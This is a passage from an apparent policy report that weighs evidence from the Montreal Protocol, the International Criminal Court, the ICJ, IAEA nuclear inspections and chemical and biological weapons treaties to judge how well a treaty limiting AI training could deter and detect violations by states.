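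The rules could also change as knowledge improved. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* reports that members submit data on the chemicals every year and review the controls at least every four years, after panels of scientific, technical and economic experts have assessed them. Members have amended the Protocol five times, most recently in Kigali in 2016 to cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many products and turned out to warm the climate. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* reports that full participation in the Kigali amendment was expected to reduce warming by 0.4°C by 2100, and that the amendment kept the penalty of losing market access. A treaty that limits AI training would need to adapt even faster, because training methods keep getting more efficient.

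Members' own reports did not reveal the Montreal Protocol's most serious known violation. In 2018, scientists announced that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities took action. Anyone with a sensitive enough instrument can measure CFC-11 in the air without China's permission, but a secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.

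The Montreal Protocol's success is unlikely to be only a selection effect, because almost every country joined, including many that had not planned to give up CFCs. Such wide membership also leaves no comparison group of non-members to show what would have happened without the treaty. The evidence that the treaty caused the change is the order of events and the CFC production that stopped. It is persuasive, but differs in kind from a meta-analysis. An average across environmental treaties can easily hide a success like this one.

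The main reason for caution is that ozone may have been an unusually easy problem. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of 20 years of research, describes a distinction between "benign" problems, in which states want the same thing, and "malign" ones, in which their interests conflict. Some researchers call the ozone problem benign for Europe and think this explains why European countries met their targets so quickly. CFCs were useful, but only a modest number of companies made them, and those companies could sell the replacements.

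The Protocol's features could be combined into a score for the treaty's strength. *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* does something similar for environmental treaties, using features that include membership, budget, enforcement and the ability to adapt. It measures membership by members' share of the world economy. The Convention on Biological Diversity gets only 0.714 on this measure because the United States is not a party. An AI version could use members' share of the world's AI chips. However, the model defines a treaty's capacity as the effect it would have if states fully implemented and obeyed it, so a high score would indicate that a treaty is well designed but not whether states would comply.

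A score based on the Montreal Protocol would also omit the replacements for CFCs, which were part of the market rather than the treaty. The closest equivalent for AI is the narrow AI for medicine and similar uses that MIRI's halt would allow. Companies might profit well from it, as chemical companies did from the replacements. But refrigerators work about as well without CFCs, whereas a better cancer drug would do little for a government that wants superintelligence in order to dominate its rivals.

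## Evidence on deterrence by international courts

The Montreal Protocol's penalties fall on a whole country's trade, whereas a criminal court can punish the official who gave the order. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague was established in 2002 under a treaty called the Rome Statute and can try individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It has no police and relies on governments to arrest its suspects.

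Studies of the International Criminal Court (ICC) are probably the best available test of whether an international court can deter the people who run governments. They suggest that the court has restrained some governments, mainly those that depend on foreign aid, but their findings differ on whom it deters and why. Since 2023 the court has also issued warrants for leaders of powerful or well-protected states, with much less success.

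### Fear of trial and loss of standing

Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, distinguish two ways in which a court might prevent crimes. (Simmons is the political scientist whose work on the International Monetary Fund and on human rights treaties set off some of the disputes over selection.)

*Prosecutorial deterrence* is restraint caused by fear of trial and punishment. The ICC can create this fear directly, by prosecuting people itself, or indirectly, by prompting governments to improve their own courts. The ICC may take a case only if national courts are unwilling or unable to handle it, so a government that wants to keep its officials from being tried there has a reason to try them itself.

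*Social deterrence* is restraint caused by fear of informal consequences. Foreign donors might cut aid to a government accused of war crimes, or its own soldiers and voters might turn against it. These consequences don't require a conviction, or even an arrest. The court contributes by making clear which acts other people should refuse to tolerate.

The research on ordinary crime that Jo and Simmons review suggests that the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity. The inequality used in mathematical models follows the same logic as prosecutorial deterrence but gives the two equal weight, so doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size. If the research finding also holds for governments, a model that makes up for weak monitoring of AI with a drastic penalty will overestimate deterrence.

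### Killings by governments

Jo and Simmons studied 101 states that had experienced a civil war since 1945, along with 264 rebel groups, from 1989 to 2011. During that period, 52 of the states joined the International Criminal Court. Jo and Simmons used a database built from media reports to count the civilians whom government forces or rebels deliberately killed each year. Governments killed an average of 34 civilians a year, excluding the Rwandan genocide of 1994, and rebel groups killed an average of 83.

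The analysis controlled for whether a civil war was under way, how democratic the country was, the quality of its legal system and how many civilians the rebels were killing. One version also included the country's past human rights trials, truth commissions, amnesties and peacekeeping missions, as signs of how much it already wanted justice or peace.

The main coefficient, for joining the court, is −0.632. Because the model is logarithmic, membership multiplies the expected number of deaths by e^−0.632, or about 0.53. A government expected to kill 100 civilians as a non-member would be expected to kill about 53 as a member. The standard error of 0.261 gives a 95% range of roughly 32 to 89 deaths, so the effect could be very large or fairly small. In a summary for OpenGlobalRights, Jo and Simmons warn against relying on the exact percentage, which varies with the data and the model.

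They tested social deterrence by checking whether membership mattered more for some governments. Their measure of "aid pressure" combines the economic aid a country receives with how often the *New York Times* reports on it. Joining the court had no detectable effect where this pressure was zero, and membership reduced killing more as the pressure increased. Growth in the number of human rights groups had a similar effect among members, although the statistical evidence is weaker.

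Jo and Simmons say the most significant threat to their conclusion is that political reform may lead a government both to join the court and to stop killing civilians. To address this selection effect, they compared members with non-members that had similar characteristics. The result held, but this method can't account for a government's private intentions.

### What the correction changed

The original article also reported that rebels killed fewer civilians when the ICC's prosecutor was active. Michael Broache, a political scientist, then found duplicates in the data on rebels. Jo and Simmons (2017) published a correction that removed 800 of the 2,196 observations. The table converts their coefficients into the number of deaths expected for every 100 that would otherwise have occurred.

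| Change | Governments | Rebels, as first published | Rebels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state joins the ICC | 53 | No clear effect | 171 |
| One more unit of activity by the prosecutor | 57 | 83 | 89 (weak evidence) |
| One step towards stronger national laws on these crimes | 61 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

(The prosecutor's activity is a three-year average of preliminary examinations, investigations and arrest warrants.)

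The results for governments did not change. For rebels, the benefit of prosecutions became smaller and only marginally significant, and joining the court was now associated with 71% more killing. Jo and Simmons also found no statistically significant evidence that disciplined separatist groups, which need foreign approval, behaved better once the court existed.

Membership may not have caused the extra killing by rebels. Governments sometimes join because they are fighting a brutal rebel group and want its leaders prosecuted, in which case the brutality came first. This is a reasonable explanation, but selection is as much a reason to doubt the good result for governments as the bad result for rebels.

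The more consistent finding is that rebels respond to the court's actions rather than to the treaty. According to the OpenGlobalRights summary, violence by the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda rose after the country joined the court and fell after the prosecutor announced an investigation. Jo and Simmons (2017) report in *Deterring Atrocities* that the decline remained after they accounted for the Ugandan army's success in driving the rebels out of the country.

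### Contradictory studies

*International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention* (Dancy 2024) reviews two decades of research on international criminal courts. Several studies associate joining the ICC with less repression. Others find that international prosecutions prolong some wars, because they make a settlement harder to negotiate or because a leader who might once have fled into exile now risks trial if he gives up power.

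Jo and Simmons think it odd to argue that the court is too weak to deter anyone yet frightening enough to prolong wars. But the threat of trial could easily affect people differently, giving those who have not yet committed a crime a reason to hold back and those who already have committed one a reason to keep fighting.

Researchers also disagree about who is deterred. Jo and Simmons found a stronger effect on governments than on rebels. A study of African civil wars found that the court might deter only rebels, perhaps because they were easier to arrest. Another study found that the court's interventions might increase sexual violence by government forces.

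Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions even from a single event, the ICC's 2012 conviction of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese rebel leader. Jo and Simmons cite evidence that another Congolese group, M23, then promised to respect the laws of war and became more disciplined. Broache, in a study that Dancy reviews, found that the conviction coincided with more atrocities and more recruitment of children, but he found less violence after another rebel leader, Bosco Ntaganda, surrendered to the court in 2013.

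Timing might explain some of the disagreement. Jo and Simmons mention Libya as a country where the court had little effect, but a study of daily events there found that fighters behaved better immediately after the court issued statements and warrants. Both can be true if the effect wore off quickly.

Dancy also reports that between 1998 and 2020, new civil conflicts broke out in 3.3% of country-years among members of the court and 6.1% among non-members. (A country-year is one country observed for one year.) This comparison does not adjust for any differences between the two groups, so it is weaker evidence for the court than it looks. Canada and Denmark, for example, each add a peaceful year to the members' record every year, but would have been just as peaceful outside the court. The court also doesn't prohibit civil war itself, only certain crimes committed during it. Dancy says the pattern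 needs much more scrutiny.

### Dancy's result on sentences

In his own analysis, Dancy tries to separate deterrence from another mechanism, which he calls expression. A court that convicts someone declares publicly that the act was wrong, and this might gradually change what people consider acceptable even if nobody fears arrest. He treats investigations and trials as measures of deterrence and prison sentences as a measure of expression. He reasons that sentences come years after the crimes, when potential offenders have already learned whether the court can arrest people.

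To measure punishment, he scored each prison sentence from 1 (less than a year) to 6 (life) and added up the scores over time for each country's citizens. He then related these totals to deliberate killings of civilians by governments and armed groups in every country from 1989 to 2020, again leaving out Rwanda in 1994.

Within a country, an ICC investigation was associated with about 370 fewer deaths a year, roughly seven times the average for all countries. More trials and more punishment were also associated with fewer deaths. Joining the court had no clear effect, unlike in Jo and Simmons' study. When Dancy added up sentences for a whole region or the whole world, more punishment was still associated with fewer deaths, but more trials were not. He concludes that courts prevent atrocities generally through expression, and through deterrence only in particular situations.

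The number for investigations is hard to accept as a causal effect, because prosecutors step in after exceptional violence, which usually subsides anyway. An army might kill 50 civilians in most years but 800 in one year, after which the ICC opens an investigation. Killings would probably fall by hundreds the next year even if nobody in the army knew the court existed.

A different problem with the worldwide result for sentences is that every country gets the same global total in a given year, so the 5,409 observations contain at most 32 different values, one for each year. Trials and sentences also accumulate together, because a sentence has to follow a trial. In the global model, their coefficients are almost equal and opposite, at +65 for trials and −58 for sentences. This often happens when two variables in a model move together, so the coefficients don't show that trials cause atrocities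 while sentences prevent them.

The scoring also combines the number of prison sentences with their length. Three three-year sentences count the same as one life sentence, so the result can't show whether a court should convict more people or imprison them for longer.

### Kenya

The threat of prosecution can change what leaders do without making them obey the law, as it did in Kenya. Yvonne Dutton and Tessa Alleblas interviewed former officials, journalists, academics and campaigners in Nairobi in 2015 and summarised their findings in OpenGlobalRights' *Lessons from Kenya*.

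Kenya joined the ICC in 2005. After the 2007 presidential election, political leaders organised ethnic violence that killed more than 1,000 people and displaced hundreds of thousands. Several interviewees said that Kenyan leaders had not realised when Kenya joined that the court could bring them to The Hague. Kenya depended on foreign aid and trade at the time, so social deterrence should have worked, but Dutton and Alleblas found no sign of it.

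The prosecutor later opened cases against six Kenyans, including Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, whose supporters had fought each other in 2007. The next election, in 2013, was relatively peaceful. One reason may be that an ICC judge had warned that candidates who preached hatred could face arrest. Another may be that Kenyatta and Ruto's alliance, reportedly formed in part to defeat the court, calmed the rivalry between their supporters. According to Dancy, the two men also won votes by campaigning against foreign interference.

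Dutton and Alleblas report that witnesses faced bribes, threats and disappearance while these leaders preached peace. The prosecutor dropped the case against Kenyatta in 2014, after he had become president, and judges ended the case against Ruto in 2016. Kenya itself prosecuted only a handful of low-level offenders.

One calm election in Kenya after one violent one is weak evidence that the court deterred violence, and several people interviewed in 2015 were not confident that the next election would be peaceful. Supporters of the court may still be right that the large drop in bloodshed matters more than any verdict. Kenya shows more clearly that a court can lose a case when the suspects control the country that holds the evidence. An AI inspectorate would face the same problem if the government under investigation controlled the data centre, the records and the engineers.

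### Warrants for serving leaders

The Week's *The war on the ICC* reports 34 cases and 15 people convicted in the nearly 20 years since the ICC's first trial. All 15 were Africans, and five were convicted only of tampering with the court's proceedings. That leaves ten people convicted of atrocities, so a leader who considered only the odds of imprisonment would have little to fear.

The court has since pursued more powerful people. It issued a warrant in 2023 for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, over the abduction of Ukrainian children, and warrants in November 2024 for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. Russia and Israel are not members, but the court claims jurisdiction because the alleged crimes took place in Ukraine and Palestine, which accept its authority.

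Members of the International Criminal Court have a duty to arrest Putin and Netanyahu, but Mongolia welcomed Putin in September 2024 and Hungary welcomed Netanyahu in April 2025, announcing at the same time that it would leave the court. The warrants have had some effect, since Putin stayed away from a 2023 summit in South Africa, which would have been obliged to arrest him. But missing a summit is a minor loss compared with what he hopes to gain from the war.

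In March 2025, Philippine police arrested Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, on an ICC warrant over killings in his campaign against drugs, and the government flew him to The Hague the same day. Duterte had withdrawn the country from the court in 2019, but the court keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed while a country was a member. A similar rule could supplement the strict exit terms in Scher and colleagues' treaty.

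Duterte was out of office, however, and his family had fallen out with the family of his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr. Police under a government that had become his rival arrested him on the court's warrant. His case may worry leaders who expect to lose power one day, but those who expect to stay in office for life have less reason for concern.

### Sanctions against the court

A powerful state can attack a court instead of changing the conduct that the court prohibits. In February 2025, President Trump signed an order authorising sanctions on ICC officials. *Trump's war with ICC exposes global battle over presidential immunity*, published in The Standard, describes his argument that the court has no right to prosecute citizens of countries that have not accepted its jurisdiction. The US later sanctioned 13 judges and prosecutors, including the court's president, Tomoko Akane.

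On October 9, 2026, the US sanctioned the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself. *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio's promise to continue a campaign to dismantle the court. *US sanctions* (2026) reports that the court called the measures an assault on the rule of law. According to The Week's *America's war on the ICC*, the sanctions threaten US-linked companies that do business with the court, and by December it had lost its insurer, Axa, and had to replace its American software. Common Dreams' *Trump vs. the ICC* reports that the sanctions will take full effect in early April 2027 and that eight countries, including Canada and Germany, protested.

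Some of the court's 125 members are also leaving, though most have stayed. In September 2026, Trump called on every member to withdraw (Anderson, *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up*, 2026). States that have announced their departure cited American influence and complaints that the court practises selective justice (Arab News, *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, 2026). In her annual report to the UN General Assembly, Akane said that six states had given notice during the reporting period and that a seventh had since taken steps to leave (Yeni Şafak, *ICC chief says US sanctions seek to 'obstruct course of justice'*).

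Dancy sees hostility from powerful people as a sign that the ICC matters. The prominent American officials Henry Kissinger and John Bolton campaigned against international prosecutions in 2001, which he suggests they would not have done unless they were afraid. He also reports that Netanyahu put off demolishing a Bedouin village because he feared it would lead the ICC to intervene, as Israel's foreign minister confirmed in 2019. This is good evidence that the court can influence even a non-member. But fear of a court deters crime only if obeying the law is the easiest way to escape punishment, and a government may be able to escape it more easily by cutting off the court's access to banks, software and insurance.

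An AI agency would be vulnerable in the same way, since it would probably depend on American software and cloud computing. Its designers could reduce the danger by giving the agency its own computers and several years of funding in advance. It would be harder to keep inspectors' bank accounts from being frozen.

### Courts that judge states

If the US and China disagreed about whether one of them had broken an AI treaty, they would be more likely to need a court that judges states. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) does this, but only if both sides consent. States can consent by submitting a particular dispute, by joining a treaty that sends disputes to the court, or by accepting its jurisdiction in advance for disputes in general.

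Constanze Schulte found in *Compliance with Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (2004) that states had generally carried out the court's final judgments but had complied much less with its interim orders. These orders, which tell a state what to do while a case continues, would matter most in an AI emergency. In March 2022, the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, but Russia continued them.

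The form of consent seems to affect whether states comply. Libya and Chad agreed to let the court decide who owned a strip of desert that they had fought over for years. When the judges awarded all of it to Chad in February 1994, Libya withdrew its troops within four months. By contrast, the US denied that the court had jurisdiction over a case brought by Nicaragua, and refused to take part once the judges disagreed. In 1986, the court ruled that the US had acted illegally by supporting armed rebels and mining Nicaragua's harbours. The US, which had already withdrawn its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, then vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

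Selection effects probably explain much of this difference. A government that voluntarily submits a dispute can usually accept losing it, and may even want a ruling that lets it give way without seeming weak. A high rate of compliance in such cases is therefore weak evidence of how a state would respond to an order to shut down an AI project it believed its survival depended on.

Neither the US nor China currently accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction in general, so an AI treaty would need a clause sending disputes there. Even then, either country could veto enforcement by the Security Council, much as each can veto findings against itself in Scher and colleagues' draft.

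### Lessons for rules on AI

The evidence on prosecutions gives some support to the idea that an AI agency would deter violations better if it acted on them visibly. In Jo and Simmons' corrected results, rebels responded weakly to the prosecutor's actions and did not respond favourably to a state's membership of the International Criminal Court. Kenya's leaders ignored the court until it named suspects. A scenario that assumes full deterrence as soon as states sign a treaty is therefore too optimistic, because the agency would first need to show that it investigates.

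Social deterrence is less promising. It worked best against governments that needed foreign aid, which the US and China do not need. Public opinion is also less settled on AI than on atrocities. Almost everyone condemns the deliberate killing of civilians, but a government could present an illegal training run as medical research or national defence, and many of its citizens would believe it.

The ICC would also do little to deter dangerous AI development in countries outside its membership, which include the US, China, Russia and India. The Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, does not make such development a crime. Even if it did, an American or Chinese company could train a model entirely at home, whereas the court could seek the arrest of Putin and Netanyahu only because their alleged crimes took place on the territory of countries that accept its jurisdiction.

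A more basic problem is that criminal courts act after the crime and take years, while in Gan's model of a pause a secret project can overtake the leader in less than 12 months. A trial after someone had built an uncontrollable superintelligence would be pointless. Deterrence would have to come from punishing earlier offences, such as hiding chips or lying to inspectors, while there was still time to stop the project. The penalties would also need to give a government that had already cheated a reason to stop, since one that expected the full punishment either way might as well finish the project.

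National courts could do more than international ones. In Jo and Simmons' study, stronger national laws against atrocities were associated with 39% fewer killings by governments. An AI treaty could require each member to make banned training a crime under its own law. An engineer with a career and a family is much easier to arrest than a head of state, and probably easier to deter. Such laws would work against a company that hid a project from its government, but not if the government had ordered the project, because the prosecutors would work for that government.

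## What arms control inspections have detected and stopped

Unlike a criminal court, which acts after the harm, an arms inspectorate is supposed to find a weapons programme before it produces a weapon. Scenario writers who want a strong institution for AI therefore tend to choose the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Kilian and colleagues named it in their definition of strong governance, and in *Licensed Utopia* it enforces the licences for advanced AI. The real agency can't enforce anything. Its inspectors have caught several governments breaking nuclear rules, but other governments decided how to respond, and they often did little.

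### How nuclear safeguards work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, lets five members keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The other members promise not to acquire any. They must also sign a safeguards agreement that opens them to IAEA inspection, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* explains. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank.)

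A state first declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors then compare the declaration with each plant's records, weigh and sample the material, and install seals and cameras. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of weapons-grade uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If the inspectors find only 490 kg, the missing 30 kg contains about 27 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a bomb. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for one weapon.

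Accounting becomes less reliable for detecting theft as plants get bigger. At a plant that handles 5,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1% is 50 kg, so the books alone could not rule out a theft of that size. The seals and cameras are there partly to help detect thefts that the books would miss.

If the evidence suggests a violation, the IAEA's board of 35 governments votes on whether the state has failed to comply. The board can then report the state to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions. Any of the Council's five permanent members, the same five countries that are allowed to keep nuclear weapons, can veto them.

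Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in one year, at over 1,400 facilities, and that the agency drew conclusions about 179 states. That is about ten days per facility. Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty calls for continuous monitoring of declared data centres. If that meant one American and one Chinese inspector on site every day, 14,000 days would cover only 19 data centres for a year.

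The five nuclear powers accept IAEA inspections voluntarily, and only at civilian facilities they offer. The agency has therefore never had to confirm that the United States or China was restraining a military programme, which would be the main job of an AI inspectorate.

### Has the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons?

According to CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. This record is partly a matter of definition, because a state that leaves before testing its first bomb doesn't count against the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all built nuclear weapons, never joined. The record is consistent both with the treaty working and with states that wanted a bomb avoiding it.

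Statisticians have tried to separate these explanations. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites 13 quantitative studies with varying results and discusses whether statistics can answer the question at all.

The most careful attempt is probably Fuhrmann and Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). It uses a method Lupu developed earlier to estimate each state's willingness to make such commitments from the treaties it has joined, then compares NPT members with non-members that seemed about equally willing. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

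Matching countries by how many treaties they sign removes some of the selection effect, but a country that readily signs treaties may still want nuclear weapons. Pakistan has joined many treaties but stayed out of the NPT because India did. A study that matched Pakistan with a country that signs about as many treaties but has no nuclear-armed neighbour would attribute to the NPT a difference caused by geography.

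The data are also limited, because perhaps twenty countries have ever seriously tried to build nuclear weapons. Almost every country is now a member of the NPT, so a few unusual non-members strongly affect any estimate. Comparing the years before and after 1970 doesn't solve the problem, because American security guarantees and controls on nuclear exports also discouraged proliferation. The treaty probably reduced the spread of nuclear weapons somewhat, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

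Fuhrmann and Lupu's work also gives a reason to expect inspections to have some effect even if inspectors rarely catch anyone. As CSIS summarises it, the treaty reduces uncertainty about what other states are doing and intend to do. A government that can see that its neighbour has no bomb programme has less reason to start one. Inspections of data centres could reduce the pressure to race in the same way, if the reassuring reports were true.

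### Iraq: declared sites and secret ones

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found nearly all of it where it should have been. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis worked on a secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb, partly in other buildings at the research complex that the inspectors visited.

Inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the Security Council gave them far greater powers to search. The IAEA's accounting of nuclear material had worked reasonably well, but it could only show whether declared material was missing. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives it more information and access to places that a state hasn't declared. Many states have since accepted it.

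Inspectors who could visit only declared data centres would likewise miss a forbidden training run, since a government that wanted to carry one out would do it somewhere else.

### North Korea: detected but not stopped

In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Chemical analysis of samples taken by inspectors indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. The inspectors asked to examine two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. In 1993, the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no penalty.

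The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which froze its plutonium production from 1994 in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors confirmed the freeze, which lasted about eight years. In 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. By 2017 it had carried out five more tests.

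In terms of the deterrence inequality that modellers use, North Korea faced a high chance of detection but a low chance of a serious penalty, so more inspectors would hardly have helped. The most effective measure was the freeze, which gave North Korea something to lose, but it worked only while both governments preferred the deal to the alternative.

### Iran and the 2015 deal

In 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant, and the IAEA began a long investigation. The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when it didn't.

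Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its programme in exchange for relief from these sanctions. It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, compared with about 90% for a weapon, and would accept much closer inspection. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

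The inspectors reported these steps as they happened. Like the pause in *Unstable Pause*, the deal collapsed without any secret cheating that better monitoring could have caught.

The negotiators also made sure that Russia or China could not use a veto to stop sanctions on Iran from returning. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, if a participant complained of serious violations, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. France, Germany and the UK used this mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on September 27.

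However, somebody still had to apply the sanctions, which remain legally in force. Russia and China deny that they are valid, and the committee that should oversee them did not meet once in the following year, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. On September 17, 2026, the two countries vetoed an extension for the experts who were supposed to monitor compliance, according to *ΟΗΑ*, a Greek news report from enikos.gr. In 2024, Russia had ended the work of a similar panel on North Korea.

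An AI treaty could copy this mechanism, and that would improve on Scher and colleagues' draft, which lets China veto a finding against itself. But an automatic penalty may not be enforced if the accused state or its allies make up a large part of the world economy.

### What the strikes on Iran did to the inspections

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in.

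The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports the IAEA's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the attacks. At 60%, this would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants at the centre of the programme.

They also interrupted the inspections. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors in late June 2025. By November they had returned to many of the undamaged sites, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board (IAEA, 2025). Then a second war began on February 28, 2026. In a report that November, the agency said its inspectors had been able to visit the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes the agency's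 admission that it can't conclude "that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material.

The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% remains at one site, which would be nearly enough for five bombs. It knows even less about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing started. The inspectors still don't know exactly where it is. Libnanews also notes that a failure to verify is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

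Supporters of the strikes can reasonably answer that two decades of inspections and sanctions had left Iran close to having weapons-grade uranium, while a few days of bombing wrecked its enrichment plants. But the bombing left an unknown amount of dangerous material in places nobody outside Iran can check. Scher and colleagues' treaty, which permits strikes on data centres as a last resort, carries a similar risk. Missiles could destroy a data centre, but the country's government might move the surviving chips and the trained model, and would be unlikely to let inspectors back in to look for them.

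The IAEA board referred Iran to the Security Council again on September 9, 2026, by 23 votes to 3. Russia and China voted against. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, who called the move "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block any action.

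Iran's ambassador in Vienna has since said that inspections will never return to their earlier level, according to JawaPos.com's *Iran*. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that the country's nuclear chief took a similar position on November 29, adding that Iran had built underground sites because of the threat of attack. American officials consider the danger an excuse and point out that inspectors have worked in Ukraine throughout the war. But Iran's fear is surely real, since two countries have bombed the sites inspectors want to see.

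### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and joined it, but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees.

In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but couldn't prove it, because they had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992.

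Emery-Xu and colleagues count biological weapons among those that major powers have given up. The Soviet case weakens that example and suggests that a treaty without inspections can do harm if one side honours it while the other uses it as cover. It also supports Scher and colleagues' proposal to offer asylum to whistleblowers, because a defector revealed information that had not emerged during a decade of suspicion.

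The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had taken them away by the middle of 2014, even though the country was in a civil war.

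But Syria had not declared everything. In April 2017, another sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government, and Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate a few weeks later. The OPCW set up its own team to identify those responsible. That team blamed Syria for further attacks, and in 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, which probably mattered little to the Syrian government.

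Syria probably acted differently in 2013 and 2017 because it expected different consequences. In 2013, it faced an imminent American attack, and Russia, its main ally, wanted it to disarm. By 2017, Russia was protecting it. The treaty and the inspectorate were the same, so a model that gave the Chemical Weapons Convention a single strength score would not reflect this change.

### Why states refuse inspections

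A state may refuse inspections because it plans to cheat, or because it fears that inspections would leave it open to attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that monitoring close enough to reassure one side may also reveal how to attack the other.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. If the first state arms in secret, it has a probability λ of succeeding in each period. Monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded with probability τ. Let S be the benefit of the deal that the state would lose if caught, G its gain from arming successfully, and k the cost of trying. If we ignore the discounting of future years, the state keeps the deal when

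[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitoring needs to catch about 22% of unsuccessful attempts. If the chance of success is 20%, it has to catch about 63%. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs much closer inspection.

The model also has an upper limit on how close inspections can be. Closer inspection gives the monitoring state more military information, and past some point that state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If that point comes when inspections can catch 50% of attempts, a deal on the slow weapon is possible at any detection rate between 22% and 50%, but a deal on the fast weapon is impossible because it would need 63%.

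In Coe and Vaynman's theory, fear of cheating can't by itself explain why arms control is rare. Without an upper limit on inspections, states could always reach a deal by adding inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile. The explanation also requires the inspections that would remove this fear to be dangerous.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq after 1991. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons, but Coe and Vaynman argue that he was mainly trying to protect himself from being found. The CIA was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and had placed agents in inspection teams, and the security service that dealt with inspectors also guarded his life. *Verifying International Agreements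 on AI* noted that a refusal to cooperate may be informative, but Iraq's refusal helped persuade the United States to invade over weapons that didn't exist.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because its stocks of weapons were very low. Ministers feared inspectors would expose the "bareness of the cupboard" and destroy France's confidence in British protection. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count without inspections.

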